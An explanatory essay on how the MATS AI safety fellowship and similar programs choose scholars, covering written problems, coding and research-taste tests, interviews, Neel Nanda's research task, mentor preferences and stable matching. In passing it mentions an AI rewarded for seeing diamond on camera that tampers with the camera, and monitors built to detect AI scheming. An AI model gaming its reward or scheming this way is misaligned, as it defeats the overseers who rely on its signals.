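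According to *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, MATS told applicants in 2026 that a strong answer to a mentor's question typically takes 45 to 90 minutes. The applicant spent about two hours on each, much of it thinking up research ideas, although the answers averaged only about 320 words. Questions like this show a mentor whether an applicant can find something worth doing in the mentor's area, which a résumé doesn't show.

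SPAR advises applicants to answer every part of a project's questions, give evidence, and explain both what a solution is and why it works. It also suggests naming particular tools, models and papers instead of claiming "ML experience". Specifics are more useful to a mentor with a hundred answers to read, because the mentor can look them up.

MATS says that some streams ask for a full research proposal. In 2022, it also let people apply with their own proposal instead of under a mentor's agenda, but said this route would probably be more selective.

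A proposal is most useful to a mentor whose scholars choose their own projects. In Autumn 2026, MATS listed a biosecurity mentor who gave scholars wide freedom to choose what to work on, and a cybersecurity stream in which scholars were assigned a direction. The biosecurity mentor would have good reason to care whether an applicant can pick a question, while the ability to carry out someone else's plan would matter more in the cybersecurity stream.

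Proposals also favour applicants who know the mentor's current interests, which the mentor's papers may not reflect. The Summer 2024 applicant whom twelve mentors invited to interview read the mentors' past papers closely, then found that some of the mentors had moved on to unrelated subjects.

### The 2022 problem set

The most demanding written questions came from Vivek Hebbar and Nate Soares, who shared a stream in the Winter 2022 cohort. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises*, a post from that autumn, reproduces them. The instructions call them "basically research questions" and say good answers would be valuable as research. Soares's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), planned to award prizes of probably about $5,000 for excellent answers.

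For the first problem, applicants had to choose a published proposal for aligning an AI and a specific task for the AI, such as guarding a diamond against robbers and drones. They had to describe the training process in as much detail as they could. Then they picked two or three arguments from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect alignment to fail. They wrote about 250 words on each, covering what it meant for the proposal, whether it was valid, what exactly would go wrong, and what loopholes the argument had. Finally, they suggested a way around one of the arguments and said whether they thought it would work.

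The second problem gave applicants an infinitely fast computer and replaced human values with a much simpler goal, maximizing the amount of diamond in the universe. They had to design a system that would pursue this goal, ideally in detailed pseudocode (an outline of a program), and write down every difficulty they noticed.

These assumptions remove two familiar obstacles, limited computing power and the vagueness of human values. But the designer still has to connect the program's goal to actual diamond. For example, if the program gets a reward whenever a camera shows diamond, it can earn the same reward by tampering with the camera. According to the instructions, the question largely tests whether applicants can think concretely. Applicants who found no promising scheme could submit their failed ideas and explain why they failed.

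Every applicant had to attempt one of these two problems. A third task was to summarize a long technical post, using at most 100 words for the main idea and 100 for what would have to be true for that idea to work. This was mainly meant to find people who could explain technical work well. A fourth was to analyze one point in Yudkowsky's list or in a response to it by other alignment researchers.

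These questions would be hard to bluff through, and they show how someone behaves when a problem has no known solution. However, they favour people who already know the literature and see the problem roughly as MIRI does. Ines, the hypothetical mathematician, might do well on the diamond problem and badly on the first one because she hadn't read the proposals. The post praises the exercises for making people focus on core problems and notice their own confusion, but has no data on whether good answers led to good research.

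A year later, *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* still warned that many mentors set "challenging candidate selection questions". Most streams now ask for much less. One likely reason is the amount mentors would have to read. A full answer to the first problem would take at least 1,000 words, so 200 applicants would produce at least 200,000.

### Tests

Tests are quicker to mark. In Summer 2024, a few mentors followed up their written questions with the CodeSignal coding test or a timed exercise in a coding notebook. The applicant with twelve interview invitations had recently taken CodeSignal for a job application at Anthropic and sent in the same score. Reusing a score is convenient for applicants, but it gives every mentor the same information.

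Other tests are meant to measure judgment. In Summer 2026, some MATS streams used a research-taste test, which MATS describes as a structured exercise in evaluating a hypothetical research direction. The scenario involved nanobots, so knowing the machine-learning literature presumably didn't help much. The applicant who took MATS's research-taste assessment for Autumn 2026 said it mostly involved generating hypotheses and deciding which follow-ups to do first. They thought it tested whether they could reason well without becoming overconfident or distracted by irrelevant details.

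Mentors were more likely to rank applicants with higher grades. They ranked 26 of the 55 people with the top grade and 6 of the 50 with the lowest. They may have relied on the grades, or they may have seen the same strengths elsewhere in the application.

MATS used a writing test for policy and governance, where a coding test would make little sense. About 82 people took it in Summer 2026, according to MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*.

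### Interviews

MATS says that most of its streams, but not all, hold interviews in the final stages of selection. In 2025, it told applicants that they might still be under consideration even if nobody had contacted them about an interview.

The most detailed account is again from the Summer 2024 applicant. Most of their interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and one took 75. Some invitations gave the odds. One mentor, for example, would interview nine people out of 200 and accept one. Mentors most often asked for research ideas on a question they planned to work on, such as how to detect deception by a model. They often asked follow-up questions to make the ideas more concrete. They also asked about career plans and sometimes about machine learning. None asked for a mathematical formula or a story about overcoming a challenge. A few asked no questions and just offered to answer the applicant's.

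This kind of interview shows what people do with an idea when someone questions it, which is a large part of working with a mentor. It also favours people who think quickly out loud. The applicant concluded that they had spent too long studying papers, as if for an exam, and should have practised coming up with ideas.

The applicant also concluded that written answers mattered less than they had assumed. They answered questions from 13 mentors, and only three of those mentors invited them to interview. The other invitations presumably came from mentors who had set no questions, had asked for follow-up work, or hadn't received an answer. The applicant ran out of time for one mentor's questions, but that mentor still interviewed them and offered them a place.

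But this applicant had an unusually good résumé. They had worked on a well-known benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from models and on tests of AI autonomy at METR, a research nonprofit. Mentors asked about these two projects most, and those who had read about them may not have needed an essay. The Autumn 2026 applicant, who had no such record, thought they got an interview mainly because of a written answer. Written answers probably matter most for applicants whose past work isn't enough to convince mentors.

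### Neel Nanda's research task

Nanda's scholars work on interpretability, and he chooses them without interviews. He asks every applicant to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, working on a research problem they choose. They then send him a write-up and an executive summary, for which they can take up to two extra hours. General study beforehand doesn't count towards the limit. Nanda provides a long list of suggested problems and examples of successful applications. Applicants can submit existing work, but he holds it to a higher standard.

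About 32 applicants go on to a paid, five-week online phase. For the first three weeks they work part-time, reading, attending talks and trying out small projects together. The last two weeks are a full-time research sprint in pairs. Nanda then chooses about eight people for the 12-week program, based largely on their sprint projects. They work in pairs again, and he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week while they write a paper.

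These details come from Nanda's instructions for the round that closed in August 2025. Ha (2025) announced the next round in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, with the same numbers of people and the same length for each phase. The time limit for the task isn't in the announcement, but it is also about 12 hours in MATS's general advice to applicants. The table combines the August 2025 instructions with the Summer 2026 dates.

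| Step | What people do | Summer 2026 dates | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research task | About 12 hours of research, then a write-up | Due 23 December 2025 | All applicants |
| Preparation | Three part-time weeks of study and small projects | From 2 February | About 32 |
| Sprint | Two full-time weeks on a project, in pairs | Until 6 March | About 32 |
| Main program | Twelve weeks in person, writing a paper in pairs | 1 June to 21 August | About 8 |

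Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. In it, the applicant forms a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. Nanda says he values clear writing, technical skill, skepticism, truth-seeking, pragmatism and good taste, by which he means choosing interesting problems and making good decisions. He advises people to try the obvious method before a fashionable one.

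Neel Nanda considers work on any interpretability problem, but he gets more excited about work that matches his interests, which have changed. He has become fairly pessimistic about reverse-engineering a model completely. MATS's *Neel Nanda* describes his current approach as pragmatic and open to simple methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning. An applicant who reads only his older papers could easily choose a problem that Nanda no longer cares much about.

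Nanda asks so much of applicants mainly because he wants to find the best ones and not "just those who look good on paper". The task comes first because screening by résumé beforehand would exclude the people he designed it to find. He also thinks that it simulates research fairly realistically and that people learn from it even if he rejects them. Some unsuccessful applicants have told him that they enjoyed it enough to decide on a research career.

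The people Nanda has accepted have varied backgrounds. He listed 33 scholars from his four most recent cohorts as of August 2025. Nine were doctoral students or recent graduates in machine learning, seven were undergraduates, five had been software engineers, and two had been traders. Of his eight scholars in Summer 2025, five had little previous experience of interpretability. This suggests that people without the usual credentials can be accepted, but it isn't evidence that he has found the best applicants. Nanda says that his assessment of people's potential is "still super noisy!"

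The noise may have several causes. Twelve hours is enough for one small project, and whether it works out depends partly on luck. The sprint gives Nanda far more to go on, about 80 hours of work per person over two full-time weeks. But because people work in pairs, it can be hard to tell who contributed what. The process also favours people with free time. Nanda warns that those with full-time jobs may struggle to fit in the online phase, and that most of its events are at bad times for people in Asia.

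About three quarters of the people in the online phase don't get into the main program with Nanda. He says the median participant rates the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, though all participants had passed the first task. In Summer 2025, five of those he didn't take found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's, now works for him and has his own MATS stream. According to MATS, Conmy interviews sprint participants whom Nanda doesn't take on, so the sprint also serves as a work test for Conmy's stream.

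Nanda's Summer 2026 deadline fell just before the other streams opened in late December, so his trainees could still apply elsewhere. MATS found 23 of them in its ordinary application process for that summer, and their central scores were mixed.

### One application for many mentors

Nanda's applicants do a lot of work for one mentor. In Summer 2026, applicants to the "Megastream" could instead submit one application and do one test for dozens of possible mentors. Anthropic and OpenAI ran this stream jointly, and it also included mentors from other organizations, such as Redwood Research. Applicants could name researchers they particularly wanted to work with, but they were considered for all of the stream's mentors.

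MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* describes a stream that reviewed about 600 applicants who had passed MATS's central stage and sent between 80 and 112 of them a five-hour take-home test in research engineering. Of the 87 who completed it, six received offers. The six scored about 32 on average, compared with 22 for the 80 whom the stream rejected after the test.

The 87 people spent about 435 hours on the test in total, or more than 70 hours for each offer. If each mentor had set a separate test, the total could have been much higher. The shared test also gave an applicant a chance with many mentors after taking only one test, but a poor result ruled them out with all of those mentors.

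The stream didn't assign mentors until the program had started. At a session organized by Anthropic, dozens of researchers pitched projects, and scholars could pitch their own. Scholars then had about a week to try projects out before submitting their preferences. From the second week, they worked on their assigned project, and the person who had pitched it was usually their main mentor. Since the projects weren't settled when people applied, it made sense to test applicants on general research engineering rather than on the skills for a particular project.

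The Megastream therefore worked much like Anthropic's own fellowship, but inside a program where most mentors choose their own scholars. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, similarly recruits for the whole group and pairs each scholar with the mentor who best fits their skills and interests.

By Autumn 2026, MATS was calling the large shared stream the "Anthropic Stream". The stream still had a single application and a pitch session. OpenAI also had at least one stream that autumn.

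### Rules on language models

MATS forbids applicants to use language models to write any part of an application unless a particular form or work test explicitly allows it. It monitors for such use and may disqualify people for it. Nanda's August 2025 instructions, by contrast, "strongly recommend" language models. Applicants could use them for code, writing, or anything else, and he provided a large file of background material to load into one. He held applicants responsible for the quality of the result and said he would reject write-ups that read like "LLM slop".

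The two rules don't formally contradict each other, because MATS allows exceptions, but they suit different kinds of assessment. Nanda wants to know how well somebody will do as a researcher, and researchers use these tools every day. MATS's rule makes more sense for an essay about an applicant's motivation or research ideas, which is meant to show what the applicant thinks. Ines's slow coding would hardly matter in Nanda's task, because a model could write most of her code, but it might get her rejected if she had to take a coding test without one.

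MATS also encourages applicants to use AI tools to understand papers and brainstorm, which leaves a grey area. If Ines talks through a mentor's question with a chatbot and then writes the answer herself, she has probably kept to the rule. She would break it if she drafted the answer alone and had the chatbot tidy it up, even though the chatbot may have contributed as much to the first answer.

A ban is also difficult to enforce. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* used Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, to check Summer 2026 applications. Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). On one question that most people answered, streams later ranked 5% of applicants whose answer was flagged and 10% of those whose answer was classified as human-written. The gap might reflect a penalty for using AI, or weaker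 applicants might have relied on it more. Pangram also makes mistakes, and MATS was especially concerned about people who aren't native English speakers and use AI only to edit. The analysis recommended a more explicit policy.

MATS labelled 24 people as having cheated on the research-taste test with AI tools. They scored 64 on average, the same as people with the top grade. MATS says in its commentary that streams didn't rank them, but its table shows that streams ranked three of them. That is 12%, the same rate as for people with the lowest grade, so mentors seem to have discounted their scores.

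Nanda doesn't have to police any of this, but he still has to work out how much of a good write-up is the applicant's own work. That gets harder as models improve, because many applicants will look alike once a model can do most of a 12-hour project. He may then learn more from which problem an applicant chooses and whether they notice when a result is wrong than from their code.

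## How much do mentors differ in whom they prefer?

Mentors' published descriptions of the scholars they want differ a lot, especially between research areas. It is harder to tell how much their actual choices differ. MATS's data from Summer 2026 show fairly convincingly that interpretability mentors gave more weight to mathematics than mentors in two other areas did. The same data are much weaker evidence about individual mentors, because most ranked only a handful of people.

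### What mentors say they want

Mentors agree on some basics. MATS tells applicants that its mentors look for commitment to making AI safe, evidence of research ability, visible results such as papers or software, and the ability to learn quickly. Many mentors also ask for independence in their stream descriptions, which makes sense if they may see a scholar for only an hour a week.

Mentors' other preferences depend on the work. Safe AI Forum, which works on coordination between China and the West, has a policy stream. According to MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, the organization wants scholars who know the key players and institutions in Chinese AI governance, follow international efforts such as the AI summits, and understand the main dangers of the most advanced models. It doesn't ask for coding or mathematical skills.

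Abram Demski, a theorist, studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system, starting with the simpler question of when an agent can trust itself. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, he requires scholars to be able to read and write mathematical proofs and to know some probability and expected utility theory. He would also like them to know updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning about its situation. He describes fit as "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill".

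Demski's formula multiplies two skills, so an all-rounder scores higher than a specialist with the same total. On a scale of 0 to 4, someone with a 4 and a 1 has the same total as someone with two 2.5s, but their products are 4 and 6.25. In a weighted sum like MATS's composite score, a great strength can make up for a weakness. Demski adds that somebody who excels at only one of the two skills could be an acceptable fit.

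Marius Hobbhahn's stream is much more practical. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and his scholars build monitors meant to detect scheming (an AI secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) without looking inside the model. He expects 80% of the work to be hands-on (MATS, *Marius Hobbhahn*). He wants people who enjoy tinkering with language models, like quick feedback, and don't mind building datasets. They also have to want to work on this project, because he won't supervise any other in the stream.

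Cozmin Ududec, of the UK AI Security Institute, studies why training a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour much more broadly. His MATS page, *Cozmin Ududec*, gives a longer list of requirements for Winter 2027. Scholars must be able to modify and debug fine-tuning code, and must have taken at least one substantial project from initial question to write-up. He also wants people who can think of competing explanations for a result, design experiments to distinguish between them, and explain exactly what a result doesn't show.

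Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher at the company Goodfire, looks at applicants' scientific background, mathematics, engineering, knowledge of the safety literature and conscientiousness. The mathematics can include advanced topics that nobody has yet used much in interpretability. He warns in MATS's *Lee Sharkey* that his list "is not a score sheet". In an earlier cohort he deliberately chose people with different strengths, some outstanding in one respect and others good at everything, and he thought this worked well.

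Ines, the hypothetical mathematician who codes slowly, would have a much better chance with some of these streams than with others. Sharkey might value her mathematics enough to overlook her slow coding. Demski might too, if Ines were also good at philosophy. She would be a worse fit for Hobbhahn, and Safe AI Forum would have no obvious reason to take her.

### Differences within a research area

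Mentors in the same track can also want very different people. On the empirical track, MATS's *AI Village* describes a stream that studies AI agents left running for long periods on their own computers. Its mentor wants good writers who have scientific publications or a well-read blog and, ideally, a portfolio of infographics. Another empirical stream listed by MATS builds simplified mathematical models of deep learning and asks for a background in statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics. In the policy track, MATS's *Policy and Governance* lists one mentor who wants some background in subjects such as national security or game theory, and another who wants people who can produce a new paper with little help and ideally have already written relevant ones.

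Interpretability streams also vary. MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt* asks for experienced software engineers or talented researchers who can start quickly, and treats machine-learning experience as a bonus. Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, who run the research group Simplex, welcome scholars who are strong in mathematical modelling, machine-learning engineering or both. MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai* describes the ideal scholar as someone who moves fast and has either research experience, such as a doctorate in any field, or engineering experience.

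The choice of track can matter for someone like Ines. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists the Simplex stream under both empirical work and theory for Winter 2027. Theory applicants don't take the central coding assessment, so she could presumably apply to the same two mentors through the theory track without first being screened out for slow coding.

Mentors' stated preferences are limited evidence of whom they will choose. They write these descriptions before seeing any applicants, partly to attract people and partly to put off those who wouldn't enjoy the work. A mentor may ask for five qualities and then choose mostly on one of them.

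### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

MATS has also asked AI safety organizations whom they want to hire. In the winter and spring of 2024, it interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organizations and funders. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes three types of researcher based on these interviews.

*Connectors* are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory with experiments and often start new lines of research. *Iterators* are strong experimentalists who test ideas quickly and use each result to decide what to do next. *Amplifiers* know enough to do research but are best at communicating and at managing people and projects.

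Most organizations wanted iterators. Safety teams at the large AI companies had long lists of experiments and needed people to run them. Small organizations had often formed around one connector's ideas and had little need for another connector. One interviewee, asked whether their organization could use another "big ideas" person, replied that the ideas "would have to be really good". Organizations with between 10 and 30 staff wanted amplifiers most because they needed managers. Academics also wanted iterators most, but they valued connectors more than the companies and small organizations did.

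These preferences were mostly about employees, and a mentor choosing a scholar for three months might accept more risk. But a stream is a bit like a very small organization, where the mentor supplies the ideas and needs someone to carry them out. yams and colleagues thought the field might be attracting too many inexperienced connectors, because many seemed to be applying to MATS while few organizations wanted to hire them.

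They also found connectors harder to identify. An iterator's papers, code and test results are fairly easy to compare with other people's, but most interviewees thought recognizing a good connector took long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. Some MATS mentors already interviewed more than a tenth of their applicants and relied mainly on those interviews.

MATS repeated the exercise with 23 interviews in late 2025. Technical organizations still preferred iterators, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more routine experimental work. Interviewees had already found that experienced engineers got more out of AI tools than junior engineers, who often accepted bad code. If mentors think the same way, they may soon give less weight to fast execution than the descriptions above suggest.

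### What mentors chose in each area

MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the Summer 2026 streams by research area and tests which of the central grades were associated with being ranked by at least one stream in that area. Three areas had enough ranked applicants for this test: interpretability; dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether models could do things like help someone make a weapon; and control and oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems and limit the harm they could do.

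The table gives the size of each group and a standardized coefficient for each of the five grades.

| | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| People who applied | 604 | 699 | 627 |
| People ranked | 41 | 60 | 59 |
| Applicants with all five grades | 325 | 335 | 325 |
| Research, adjusted for relevance | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
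| Machine-learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

Mentors in different research areas differ most on mathematics. Applicants one standard deviation higher in mathematics had about three times the odds of being ranked in interpretability, but only about 16% higher odds in control and oversight and about 10% lower odds in evaluations. MATS's commentary describes the mathematics weight in control and oversight as "strongly negative", but the table gives +0.15, which is more likely to be right.

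For soft skills, the biggest gap is between control and oversight, where an applicant one standard deviation stronger had about 58% higher odds, and evaluations, where the odds were 35% lower. Evaluation mentors are unlikely to dislike people who communicate well. MATS suggests that the soft-skills grade may mean different things in different streams. It also warns that a negative coefficient can be a side effect of overlap between the grades. If two grades usually rise together, the model may overestimate the effect of one and offset this with a negative coefficient for the other.

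MATS gives no margins of error for these coefficients, but the sample sizes allow a rough estimate. If streams ranked people with complete grades at about the same rate as everyone else, each coefficient has a standard error of at least about 0.2. A difference between two areas would then need to be nearly 0.6, possibly more, to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The weight of mathematics in interpretability exceeds its weight in the other two areas by 1.27 and 1.01, well beyond that threshold. The soft-skills gap of 0.89 between evaluations and control is probably real too, though less certain. The software engineering gap of 0.40 between control and interpretability could easily be due to chance.

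The exact size of the mathematics coefficient is less reliable than the difference. Each model probably used rankings of only 20 to 30 people, and models with five attributes and so few cases tend to produce coefficients that are too large.

Differences between the areas' applicants are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. The numbers of applicants to the three areas add up to 1,930, but only 1,059 people applied to any MATS stream that summer, so many must have applied in two or three of the areas.

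An area's average can still hide differences between its mentors. The five grades separated ranked from unranked applicants well in interpretability (AUC 0.84) but only moderately in evaluations (AUC 0.67). The evaluations group was quite mixed. For instance, it included a stream on biological risk and security, and the group's mentors may have wanted different things that partly cancelled out. MATS's *Jacob Merizian* describes a mentor in this field who lists some technical experience as "a big plus" but says he is open to a wider variety of skills.

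In response to these differences, MATS suggested giving mentors an extra advisory score suited to their area, alongside the composite. An interpretability score would presumably give mathematics much more weight than the 7% it has in the composite, which would help Ines once she reached the mentors. It wouldn't help her reach them unless MATS also used it in the central screen.

### Why the figures for individual streams are less useful

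The rank correlations between streams' lists and the composite are harder to interpret. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* reports them for 25 streams that ranked between 5 and 24 people each. They range from −0.60 to +0.88, the two figures mentioned earlier. MATS concludes that streams vary substantially and that some follow the composite closely, but it warns that many of the lists are short.

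The warning is more important than the conclusion. Suppose that a mentor's order has nothing to do with the composite. With *n* people on the list, and no ties, the rank correlation will be zero on average, but any single list will miss zero by some amount, and the variance of these misses is

1 / (*n* − 1).

The standard deviation is the square root of this, which is 0.50 for a list of five people, 0.33 for ten and 0.21 for 24. A correlation of +0.5 or −0.5 is therefore not unusual for a list of five, even if the mentor has never seen the score.

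MATS doesn't estimate how much the correlations would vary by chance across all 25 streams, but this can be estimated from the list lengths in its table. Seven streams ranked five people, five ranked six, and only seven ranked ten or more. The average of 1 / (*n* − 1) over the 25 streams is 0.169, so chance would give a standard deviation of about 0.41. The actual correlations have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.42. Chance alone would therefore produce nearly all the variation in the table.

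The table fits this. All nine correlations above +0.5 or below −0.5 come from lists of eight people or fewer. The correlations for the seven streams that ranked at least ten people range only from −0.37 to +0.25.

This doesn't show that mentors have the same preferences. If streams' true correlations with the composite had a standard deviation of 0.2, which would be considerable, the expected spread would rise only from 0.41 to about 0.46. Twenty-five short lists can't reliably distinguish the two. The table also compares mentors with the composite, not with each other. Two mentors who both ignore the composite could agree completely or disagree about everyone. Some of the 25 are also theory or policy streams, which MATS didn't design the composite for.

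For 19 of the streams, the table also names the grade that correlated most strongly with the mentor's order. This is even weaker evidence of the mentor's preferences, because the strongest of five correlations is more likely to be high by chance. If a mentor ranked five people at random, and the five grades were unrelated to each other, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one grade had a correlation of at least 0.8 or at most −0.8. Four of the streams that ranked five people have a named grade, and for three of them the correlation is above 0.8 or below −0.8.

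There is some evidence that mentors agree. According to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, applicants with higher composite scores tended to be on more streams' lists, with a correlation of +0.25 among the 791 empirical applicants who reached mentors. This is probably partly because high scorers applied to more streams. But mentors probably do agree somewhat, since nearly all of them want people who can do research.

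### How screening hides agreement

Low correlations are also to be expected when mentors see only applicants who have already passed a screen. Suppose Holm's opinion of applicants correlates at 0.5 with the composite across everyone who applies. If MATS keeps only the top third by composite, and the scores follow a bell curve, the remaining applicants' scores are only about half as spread out. The correlation with Holm's opinion falls to about 0.29.

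Holm's opinion of each applicant is the same, but with the clearly bad scores removed, the remaining applicants have fairly similar scores, so the differences he sees between them come more from things the composite doesn't measure. The composite's AUC was lower among applicants who reached mentors than among all applicants for the same reason.

The stream correlations cover only people who were selected twice, first at the central stage and then for the mentor's list. A mentor who ranks six out of 200 applicants has already left out everyone he clearly didn't want. He may have ruled them out using something very like the composite, and then had little reason to prefer his second choice to his fifth.

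The comparison by research area is better evidence of how preferences differ than the list of streams is. It avoids the second problem because it includes people whom mentors turned down, and it covers many more applicants.

The first problem remains, and it affects some grades more than others. Research skills made up half of the composite, so the central screen must have narrowed the range of research grades much more than that of mathematics grades. The coefficients therefore probably understate how much research skills mattered to mentors. But the screen can't easily explain why mathematics counted for so much more in interpretability than in the other two areas, since most applicants in all three had passed the same one.

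### Needs, taste and noise

If Holm ranks Ines and another mentor doesn't, the two mentors may have different needs or different taste, or the difference may be noise. If they swapped projects and each then wanted the people the other had wanted before, the difference was in their needs. If their preferences stayed the same, it was in their taste. If Holm would choose differently from the same applications a month later, with nothing else changed, at least part of his decision was noise.

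The skills a scholar needs depend on the mentor as well as the project. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability mentor, highly values fast execution. In MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, he says he likes to be closely involved in projects, so he finds it easier to steer a scholar than to teach one from scratch to work fast. A scholar who is quick but unsure what to do next could therefore do well with him.

A biosecurity mentor in MATS's Autumn 2026 cohort offered strategic advice based on experience with pandemics and US research policy, but told applicants "I will not debug code" and expected them to do the technical work independently. Both mentors may have had the same idea of a good researcher, but they wanted different scholars because each mentor could make up for different weaknesses.

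Differences in preference are easier to see when two mentors work on nearly the same subject. Joshua Engels of Google DeepMind, like Ududec, studies how the later stages of training change a model's behaviour. Both listed London streams for Winter 2027 and want someone who has led a research project. But in MATS's *Joshua Engels*, Engels emphasizes finding out quickly whether a project will work and knowing when to move on. Ududec puts more emphasis on careful, reproducible experiments and ruling out other explanations.

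Engels also wants people to judge their own results well, and Ududec would presumably be unhappy with a scholar who never finished anything. Still, Engels might prefer someone who tries ten ideas in a month and drops nine, while Ududec might prefer someone who spends the month making sure that one result is right. Their projects aren't identical, so some of this difference could come from what each project needs.

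Interpretability mentors seem to value mathematical ability mostly because their projects need it. Sharkey's stream, for example, works with geometric structures inside neural networks and with measures of how briefly one can describe what a network does, and both require a good deal of mathematics. But interpretability mentors with a background in mathematics or physics might also share a preference for more mathematical ability than their projects require, and the coefficients would look the same either way.

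How a program should choose scholars depends on why mentors' preferences differ. Staff could check for most of the mentors' needs themselves. Taste is harder for staff to check for, and letting mentors follow theirs is worthwhile only if it gets them better scholars. Differences due to noise have no value, and a second reader or a longer test would usually reduce them.

Mentors' choices are probably quite noisy. A mentor with 200 applications can't read each one very carefully, and the result of a 15 to 30 minute interview depends partly on which questions come up. Even Nanda, who sees much more of his applicants' work than most mentors do, considers his own assessments very noisy. Measuring this noise would require giving mentors the same applications twice, without telling them, and seeing how many of the same people they chose.

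## How are applicants and mentors matched?

By the end of a MATS selection round, each mentor has ranked the applicants they would accept, and each applicant has ranked the streams they applied to. These rankings usually conflict, because several mentors may want the same applicant and several applicants may want the same place. In Summer 2026, 1,059 people applied to streams and only 108 joined the program. The method used to turn the rankings into offers can affect who gets in and which mentor they work with.

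Gale and Shapley (1962) introduced the best-known matching method in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, which considers how colleges with limited places should admit students who have preferences of their own. The survey *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* reports that versions of the method have since matched workers to employers in several countries and pupils to schools in Boston and New York City.

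### Stable matches

A match is *stable* if no applicant and mentor would both rather have each other than what they have now. An applicant and mentor who would are called a *blocking pair*. This definition assumes that an applicant without a place would rather have any mentor on their list than none, and that a mentor with a free place would rather give it to any acceptable applicant than leave it empty.

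In the following example, streams X and Y each have one mentor and one place, and three people have applied to both.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | |
| Ben | X | Y | |
| Chi | Y | X | |
| X's mentor | Chi | Ana | Ben |
| Y's mentor | Ana | Ben | Chi |

Gale and Shapley's procedure is called *deferred acceptance*. Every applicant first applies to their favorite stream. Each mentor provisionally keeps the best applicants they have room for and rejects the others, who then apply to the next stream on their lists. The mentors compare these newcomers with the people they are already keeping, and again keep the best and reject the rest. The acceptances become final when every applicant either has a provisional place or has no streams left to try.

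| Round | Applications | X's mentor keeps | Y's mentor keeps | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben to X, Chi to Y | Ana | Chi | Ben |
| 2 | Ben to Y | Ana | Ben | Chi |
| 3 | Chi to X | Chi | Ben | Ana |
| 4 | Ana to Y | Chi | Ana | Ben |

Ben has now tried both streams, so the procedure ends with Chi at X, Ana at Y and Ben without a place.

Ana and Chi each got their second choice, and swapping places would give both their first. But Y's mentor would then have Chi, the mentor's last choice, while Ben had no place. Ben and Y's mentor would rather be matched with each other, so the swap isn't stable.

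In an ordinary job market, a blocking pair can make their own arrangement. *Two-Sided Matching Markets in the ELLIS 2020 PhD Program* (Mordig, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that only stable matches are likely to last. A MATS mentor would find it harder to break a match, because MATS provides the stipend and housing. But Ben could still reasonably complain that he lost his place to someone the mentor wanted less.

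Deferred acceptance also makes it safe for applicants to be honest about their preferences. Ben loses nothing by putting X first, because Y's mentor considers him just as seriously in round 2. But if first-round matches were final, X's mentor would take Ana, Y's mentor would take Chi, and Y would be full by the time Ben applied there. Ben would have done better to put Y first, because Y's mentor would have chosen him over Chi. Such a system gives applicants a reason to rank the streams they expect to get above the ones they want.

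National Matching Services' *How It Works*, written by a company that runs matches for training programs, therefore tells applicants to rank by true preference and ignore their chances. In theory, the side that goes first gets the better deal when more than one stable match exists. The company cites research on the American market for new doctors in which letting the training programs go first, instead of the applicants, would have changed only about 0.1% of matches. Letting the mentors go first makes no difference in the example, because X's mentor would start by offering a place to Chi, Y's mentor would start by offering one to Ana, and neither applicant would get another offer.

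The standard procedure assumes that a mentor's opinion of one applicant doesn't depend on which other applicants the mentor gets. But Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher who once deliberately picked scholars with different strengths, might want Ines only if he also had a fast coder, and he can't express that in a ranked list.

### When mentors decide early

If X's mentor reads applications as they arrive and fills the place before Chi applies, the mentor chooses between Ana and Ben, and takes Ana. Y's mentor waits for the deadline, chooses between Ben and Chi, and takes Ben. Chi gets no place, even though X's mentor would have liked Chi most. Both would have done better if X's mentor had waited or Chi had applied sooner.

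Y's mentor is also worse off, because they get Ben instead of Ana, but Ana and Ben are both better off. Rolling review can therefore help early applicants even if no mentor intends to favor them.

Most SPAR mentors use rolling review, which lets them spread the work over several weeks. Reading applications early causes problems only when a mentor promises someone the place, or uses up all their interview slots, before seeing all the applications. SPAR doesn't plan to send decisions until after the deadline, so a mentor could in principle still change their mind about an early favorite.

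The same thing can happen between fellowships, because they make their offers on different dates. If Astra offers Ines a place while Holm is still reading MATS applications, Ines has to choose between a certain place and a possible better one. MATS also gives people little time to decide. The applicant in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* had a few days to accept, then rushed to cancel their housing and withdraw from a master's program.

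### What MATS does with the lists

In 2025, MATS told applicants that it had previously let anyone accepted by several mentors choose between them. In Summer 2024, it made offers from the top of the mentors' lists and moved down when people declined.

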